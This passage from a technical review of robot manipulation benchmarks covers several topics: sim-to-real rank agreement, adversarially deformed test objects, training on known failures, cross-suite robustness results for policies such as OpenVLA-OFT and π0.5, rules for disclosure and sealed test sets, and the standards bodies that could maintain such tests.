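The evidence is thin, however. A random ordering of five policies would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. For each kind of change, the real tests gave each policy five attempts at each of nine tasks. That is 45 attempts, which leaves a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points at 50% success. The researchers say the results are not a definitive ranking of simulators. Switching to an unfamiliar object is also a much larger change than making a handle 2 mm thicker.

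Training the policies briefly on data from REALM also raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. But more data did not always help, and with 20 demonstrations per task, the policies' sensitivity to the different perturbations matched reality less well than with no such training. A protocol therefore has to state whether policies may adapt to the simulator before the test, and with how much data.

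In their proposal for sim-to-real benchmarks, Yang and colleagues suggest comparing the robot's movements as well as its success rates. A simpler version would compare results at each stage of the task, such as the share of attempts that reach insertion.

The demand should match the claim. The following rules are inferences from these results:

- To rank policies by simulated scores, a benchmark should show a low MMRV on physical copies of its changed objects. It should also treat policies as tied if they are closer together than the simulator's usual error.
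- To say which shape or property is a policy's main weakness, it should show that the order of the shapes is the same on a robot.
- To publish a failure rate as a prediction for real use, it should show a small bias and a small average gap. Otherwise it should label the rate as simulated.

Such a check is feasible. Testing three policies on twelve printed shapes per task family, ranging from harmless to severe, would take 1,440 attempts if each policy tried each shape 40 times. At the pace that Chen and colleagues report for *RoboDojo*, about 67 seconds per attempt including the reset, this would take about 27 hours of robot time. A full physical grasping search of 6,400 attempts would take about 120 hours for a single object. It therefore makes sense to search in simulation and test a selection of the shapes on a robot.

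### Physical tests in more than one laboratory

A published printing file is the cheapest way to share a deformed object. Each laboratory can print the object and test it with its own robot, as is already possible with the printable EGAD objects. But two prints from one file are not identical. A printer that adds 0.1 mm to each side of a 9.8 mm peg leaves it no clearance in a 10 mm hole. The same error would hardly matter for a bottle, but for insertion tests, laboratories should measure each print and reject any outside a stated tolerance. All laboratories also need to use the same material, printing direction and infill, because these affect friction, stiffness and weight.

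An object kit avoids some of this variation because one supplier makes and measures all the copies. However, a kit costs more to distribute, and adding a shape requires another shipment.

Wear affects both prints and kits. Repeated insertion can round the edges of a plug and widen the socket. If a tester runs all the nominal attempts first, the deformed plugs are tested in a looser socket and may seem easier to insert than they are. Mixing the order of the shapes prevents this bias. Repeating the nominal attempts at the end would show whether the socket had changed, and a protocol could limit the number of insertions before both parts are replaced.

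With remote access, the robots and objects stay in one place, and developers test their policies on them from elsewhere. RoboDojo-RealEval, the physical part of *RoboDojo*, works this way. Chen and colleagues use one of three types of two-armed robot, with the arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions on a standard frame. Before each attempt, an operator sees a transparent image of the intended layout over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. The policy can run on its developer's own server. Three people then score each video without knowing which policy they are watching.

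Running π0.5 on all 18 tasks, ten times each, took 202 minutes. Chen and colleagues repeated the full test three times for three policies, and the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. This small spread is encouraging, but it partly reflects low success rates, because a task that a policy never completes adds no variation. Results on single tasks were much less stable. π0.5's success rate at putting items in a safe had a standard deviation of 23.1 points, which is what rounds of 20%, 20% and 60% would give. The paper describes the repeats only as independent rounds, so they are weak evidence that two laboratories would agree.

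Testing at a shared site lets every policy handle the same prints of the deformed objects. But the prints wear out with use, so the plug may be looser for a policy tested in December than for one tested in June. The host would need spare copies and would have to retest a reference policy from time to time.

RoboArena's method of comparing two policies at a time needs the least standardisation. If both policies attempt the same print in the same session, a printing error affects both, though not always equally, since an oversized plug favours the policy that copes better with tight fits. Pairwise results show which policy is better with a deformed object, but not how much the deformation reduced either policy's performance. To measure that, each session would also have to include the nominal object, which would double the number of attempts.

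| Method | Main cost | Repeatability | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing files | a printer and a robot in each laboratory | good for coarse grasps, doubtful for tight fits | differences between prints and robots |
| Object kit | manufacture and shipping | better for the objects, no better for the robots | wear, differences between robots |
| Remote robots | a staffed site with standard equipment | good overall, weak for single tasks with ten attempts | wear of shared objects, faults specific to the site |
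| Distributed pairs | many laboratories and evaluators | each scene is hard to repeat, the ranking rests on many of them | uneven choice of scenes and objects |

For insertion, a measured kit at a remote site looks like the best choice, because small differences in size matter most there. For grasping, printed files and paired comparisons would probably be accurate enough and would cover more robots. Both judgements are inferences, but an exchange between laboratories could test them. Three laboratories would each test one policy on a set of plugs that travels between them, then on plugs they print themselves. The spread of results on the travelling set would measure the effect of the robots, operators and wear, and any extra spread on the local prints would measure the effect of printing.

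## Training on the test, and keeping the test useful

Once a deformed plug's file is public, any laboratory can test a policy on that plug or train a policy on it. Training on known failures is a sensible way to improve a robot. But after a policy has been trained on a test shape, its success on that shape no longer shows how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

### Practising on the failures

Goel and colleagues call this kind of training blue-teaming. They took the insertion policies that had failed on CrashShapes and trained them further with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy's weights using rewards from trial and error. For the policy that receives positions, they trained one copy on the first deformed plug and another on the second. For the policy that receives a 3D scan, they used five deformed plugs together. They also trained every copy on the nominal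 plug. The copies they tested on the robot had no extra training on it.

| Policy and practice shape | Success on the practised shape, before and after | Success on the nominal plug, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, first plug, simulation | 25.0%; 87.8% | 96%; 87.5% |
| Positions, second plug, simulation | 45.0%; 93.8% | 96%; 96.0% |
| 3D scan, five plugs, simulation | 31.3%; 81.3% | 86%; 87.3% |
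| Positions, first plug, real robot | 22.5%; 90.0% | 90%; 85.0% |
| Positions, second plug, real robot | 55.0%; 82.5% | 90%; 95.0% |

Goel and colleagues say the training preserved performance on the original object. In simulation, it did so for two of the three tuned policies, but the one trained on the first plug failed on the nominal plug about three times as often as before (12.5% of attempts instead of 4%). If each rate comes from 128 attempts, as they specify for insertion, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The actual number of attempts may differ, because some of the published rates, such as 87.8%, do not correspond to a whole number of successes in 128 attempts.

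The robot tests included too few attempts to settle the matter. If the nominal plug also had 40 attempts, the fall from 90% to 85% and the other policy's rise to 95% are each a difference of two successes. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting a five-point fall from 96% would take about 380 attempts with each version of the policy.

A loss on the nominal plug can still be worth accepting. The first tuned policy gained 62.8 points on the deformed plug and lost 8.5 on the nominal one. If a share $w$ of a factory's plugs has the deformed shape, training pays off when

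$$62.8\,w>8.5\,(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ is above roughly 12%. A protocol should therefore require both rates after any such training.

The paper also concludes that blue-teaming improves robustness "without overfitting", but the experiments tested each policy only on shapes it had practised on and on the nominal plug. Trying each tuned policy on the other printed plug would have taken 80 more attempts, at 40 per plug. A new search against the tuned policies would also have shown whether equally damaging shapes remained.

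The position-based policy receives the arm's joint positions, the hand's position and orientation, and a target, but nothing about the plug's shape, so it cannot distinguish the two plugs before contact. It has to use a movement that suits both or react to how the hand moves when the plug touches the socket. Either skill might help with a third plug, which makes the missing test more interesting. A compromise movement might also explain the lower success on the nominal plug, although the policy trained on the second plug had no such loss in simulation.

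### Gains on objects left out of training

The thesis *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness* includes a better test of whether the benefits of training extend to new objects. It trained the grasping policy Contact-GraspNet on a mixture of original meshes and variants from CrashGen, the network that generates damaging shapes, and tested it on objects outside the training set. The comparison policy had further training on the original meshes only, so further training alone cannot explain the difference, although a larger or more varied set of meshes might.

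The reported gains are "up to 21%" in simulation and 30% on a real robot. The abstract does not specify whether these are percentage points, but it uses "percentage points" for the plug results, so the grasping gains may be relative. If the comparison policy succeeded in 60% of grasps, a relative gain of 21% would raise this to 72.6%, and a gain of 21 points would raise it to 81%. "Up to" also means that these are the best results, not the average ones. The abstract does not specify whether the test objects were deformed, so the gains are evidence of better grasping on new objects but not yet of robustness to deformation.

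### Training for one suite and testing on another

If training on perturbations makes a policy robust in general, its score should also rise on a different robustness suite. OpenVLA-OFT is one of the few policies that allow this check. Fei and colleagues used the software behind LIBERO-Plus to produce more than 20,000 successful demonstrations and trained the policy on them. It then scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.9% for a baseline version trained jointly on LIBERO's four suites.

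*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested both versions and found no overall benefit from LIBERO-Plus training. Under static shifts, the policy with that training scored 59.2% and the baseline scored 59.3%. Under runtime shifts, they scored 63.8% and 64.3%.

The camera results suggest one reason. The table gives success rates when the camera moves. For *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the figures are averages over its four suites with the static camera offset.

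| Version of OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO-Plus | *LIBERO-Pro2.0* |
|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly on the four suites | 55.6% | 13.8% |
| With LIBERO-Plus training added | 92.8% | 9.6% |
| Without a wrist camera | 10.4% | 65.0% |

LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so a policy can compensate by relying on its wrist camera. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* chooses the affected cameras case by case and may also change the alignment between them. The version without a wrist camera is by far the worst of the three on LIBERO-Plus and by far the best on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which suggests that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* often disturbs the wrist view. If so, training on LIBERO-Plus could teach a policy to depend more heavily on a camera that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* moves. This explanation is an inference, but the reversal shows that any claim of robustness to camera changes needs to define the change.

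Moving the target is closer to an object-centric test. LIBERO-Plus also changes the target's position, and training on its data raised the score for layout changes from 68.7% to 77.6%. On *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, success with a moved target fell from 47.1% to 45.0%. Success with a moved receiver rose from 33.8% to 49.6%, but almost all of the gain came from the Object suite, where success rose from 6.7% to 63.3%.

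This result covers only one policy and one pair of suites, but it shows that a gain on one robustness suite does not always appear on another.

### Training and testing on the same kinds of change

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also includes a training experiment with π0.5. The researchers chose five kinds of change, each in a static and a runtime version, and collected 800 demonstrations, or 2% of the benchmark's full training set. They added 800 ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and trained for one pass over the data. They then tested the policy on the eight evaluation tasks under the same five kinds of change.

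| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Receiver moved | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera shifted | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Robot's state changed | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

Obstacles account for about 69% of the total gain. Without them, the average rises from 54.9% to 63.6%. The large jump on obstacles is real progress for π0.5, but other systems could already do the task. LingBot-VA, which is missing from this comparison, averages about 91% on the same two obstacle tests in the main results. Testing π0.5 on obstacles of new shapes and sizes would show whether it learned to steer around what it sees or just to carry objects along a higher path.

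The eight evaluation tasks were held out only in the sense that the policy did not train on perturbed versions of them. The ordinary demonstrations came from all 40 LIBERO tasks, including these eight. There was also no comparison policy trained on the ordinary demonstrations alone, so some of the gain may come from extra practice on the basic tasks. The results cover only the five kinds of change in the training data, so they do not show whether the policy became more robust to the other 32 perturbations.

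Taken together, the experiments cover three of the four combinations that a protocol should distinguish.

| | Kind of change included in training | Different kind or definition of change |
|---|---|---|
| Object or task included in training | First deformed plug: 25.0% to 87.8% | LIBERO-Plus training, tested on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*: 59.3% to 59.2% |
| Object or task left out, at least in perturbed form | π0.5 on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*: 47.9% to 70.1% | No result in the works discussed here |

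The second column is approximate for LIBERO-Plus because some of the changes in LIBERO-Plus overlap with those in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. The empty cell matters most for a robot that will encounter both new objects and new kinds of variation.

### Disclosure and separate tracks

The following rules are inferences from these experiments. Every entry in a ranking should state:

- whether the developer trained on any test case, on other versions of a test object, or on shapes from the protocol's own generator
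- which object properties varied in the training data, and over what range
- how many demonstrations or practice attempts the training used
- whether the developer used test scores to choose between saved versions of the policy
- the nominal success rate before and after any training for robustness

Policies trained with the protocol's generator or public training objects need a separate ranking. Fei and colleagues list their own policy, trained on data from the LIBERO-Plus software, in the same table as ten policies that had no such training. Their policy leads by 9.9 points, though the table labels it clearly. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* likewise includes the version with LIBERO-Plus training in its general leaderboard and explains the difference in the caption. A policy trained on the test cases should not appear in either ranking.

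Developers have to be able to check the boundary between the tracks. A large VLA may have encountered thick screwdriver handles in its training data, so a rule against any previous experience of shape changes would be impossible to enforce. A rule covering only the use of the protocol's files and generator would be practical. Developers who cannot or will not disclose their data could enter the track for adapted policies, which allows prior exposure.

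The test objects must also be new, so the split should assign each original mesh, with all its variants, to either training or testing. Otherwise, a policy trained on 50 variants of one bottle may succeed on a fifty-first by remembering the original. To test a new kind of deformation as well, the protocol could release training bowls with altered rims and keep bowls with altered heights for the test.

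### Sealed cases and what they cost

Disclosure depends on honesty, and even an honest developer can adapt a policy to the public cases by repeatedly testing and adjusting it. A host can limit this by keeping some of the objects secret. If a policy scores 85% on the public cases and 65% on secret cases drawn in the same way, the gap is strong evidence that the policy is adapted to the public set, provided both sets have enough cases.

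Test objects are hard to keep secret. When a policy runs on its developer's own server, as *RoboDojo*'s remote physical tests allow, the developer receives camera images of every object. To keep the objects secret, the host would have to run the policy on its own computers, but companies may refuse to hand over their weights.

Repeated entries can also inflate a developer's best score, even if the test cases stay sealed. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 60%, and the host tests each on 200 sealed cases. If the sampling errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score between 66% and 67% through luck alone. The host should limit the number of entries and publish every score, including those from failed versions.

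The larger drawback is that outsiders can't examine the cases. Allada and colleagues found the nearly fixed start positions in LIBERO only because the files were public. Someone outside the host organisation should therefore inspect the sealed cases for faults and run the reference solver on them.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish most cases, seal a smaller set for one year, and release that set when the next one replaces it. At the start of the year, the host could publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed files, a short code computed from their contents that changes if anyone edits them. After the release, outsiders could recompute the hash to check that the host had not altered the test. They might find errors in the sealed cases too late to prevent a wrong ranking, but the host could still correct the ranking.

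### Regenerated cases and version numbers

Another option is to keep the generator public and draw new objects for each round. Anyone can then check the rules and produce practice cases, but the exact test objects remain unknown until the round begins. This prevents a policy from memorising particular shapes, though a developer can still train it on thousands of shapes from the same generator. The result then measures robustness within a known family of changes, which is useful if it is clearly labelled as such.

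New draws also vary in difficulty. If success rates differ between objects with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as in the earlier example, and each round uses 100 new objects, a policy's average success rate will typically differ by two or three points between rounds. An unchanged policy could therefore appear to improve. To correct for this, the host should run the same few reference policies on the old and new sets.

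New evaluation cases also need checking. At the pace of the human review in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, six rounds of checks on a new set of 335 cases would involve about 17 hours of video, which is manageable for an annual test.

Each release needs a version number that covers everything that can change a score: the full task entries described earlier, the simulator and the scoring formula. Correcting a faulty success threshold should create a new version even if the objects stay the same. Scores from different versions belong in separate tables unless someone has rerun the policies. The old files should remain available because a developer may need to repeat last year's test to find out whether a policy has improved.

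### What standards bodies cover now

Several standards organisations work on robot manipulation, but the standards and projects found for this topic deal mainly with equipment, basic capabilities and test records.

ASTM International, which develops technical standards, lists two active standards under its *Subcommittee F45.05 on Grasping and Manipulation*. F3713-25 is a practice for recording the workpiece's configuration when testing mobile manipulators, which are robot arms on moving bases. F3756-26 describes an apparatus for measuring a gripper's force.

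The same list has eight proposed new standards, including two for robotic assembly task boards, one on recording the test configuration and one on benchmarking performance. ASTM is also developing a slip-resistance test, but it would evaluate the gripper, not the policy. The closest title to a perturbation test is "Inducing Workpiece Disturbance Impairment", a work item for mobile manipulators in another copy of ASTM's list. It is unclear from the title whether the test would change the object or only move it.

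NIST has a leading role in this work. NIST's *Standards Efforts* lists working groups on grippers, assembly and mobile manipulators, with NIST contacts for the first two. NIST also leads the subcommittee's efforts on two-handed manipulation and basic tests for robot hands.

The scope of ISO 18646-3, a standard for service robots, includes grasp size, grasp strength, slip resistance, and opening hinged and sliding doors (ISO, 2021). These tests overlap with the task families discussed earlier, but the scope does not mention comparing a policy's success on nominal and deformed objects.

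The evidence is weaker for the IEEE, the engineering association. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, lists a technical committee on performance evaluation and benchmarking that he co-chairs in the IEEE's robotics society. The committee could be a forum for developing a standard for object changes, but the listing doesn't show that one exists.

### Who could maintain the test

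NIST would be a plausible host for the sealed cases. It designed the assembly task boards, and it funded and took part in the work on Geometric Red-Teaming. A university could also be the host if its staff did not enter their own policies in the sealed ranking. LIBERO-Plus and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* each trained a policy on their own perturbations and reported its gains. That is normal in research, but whoever holds the sealed cases should not also compete on them.

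The work could be split between a standards body and a test host. ASTM's subcommittee would be a natural place to set definitions, reporting forms and tolerances for printed parts, since it already has projects on test records and assembly boards. The host would maintain the meshes and software, run the sealed tests and replace the cases each year. Keeping the case files outside the formal standard would let the host fix a broken mesh without waiting for a committee to revise the standard.
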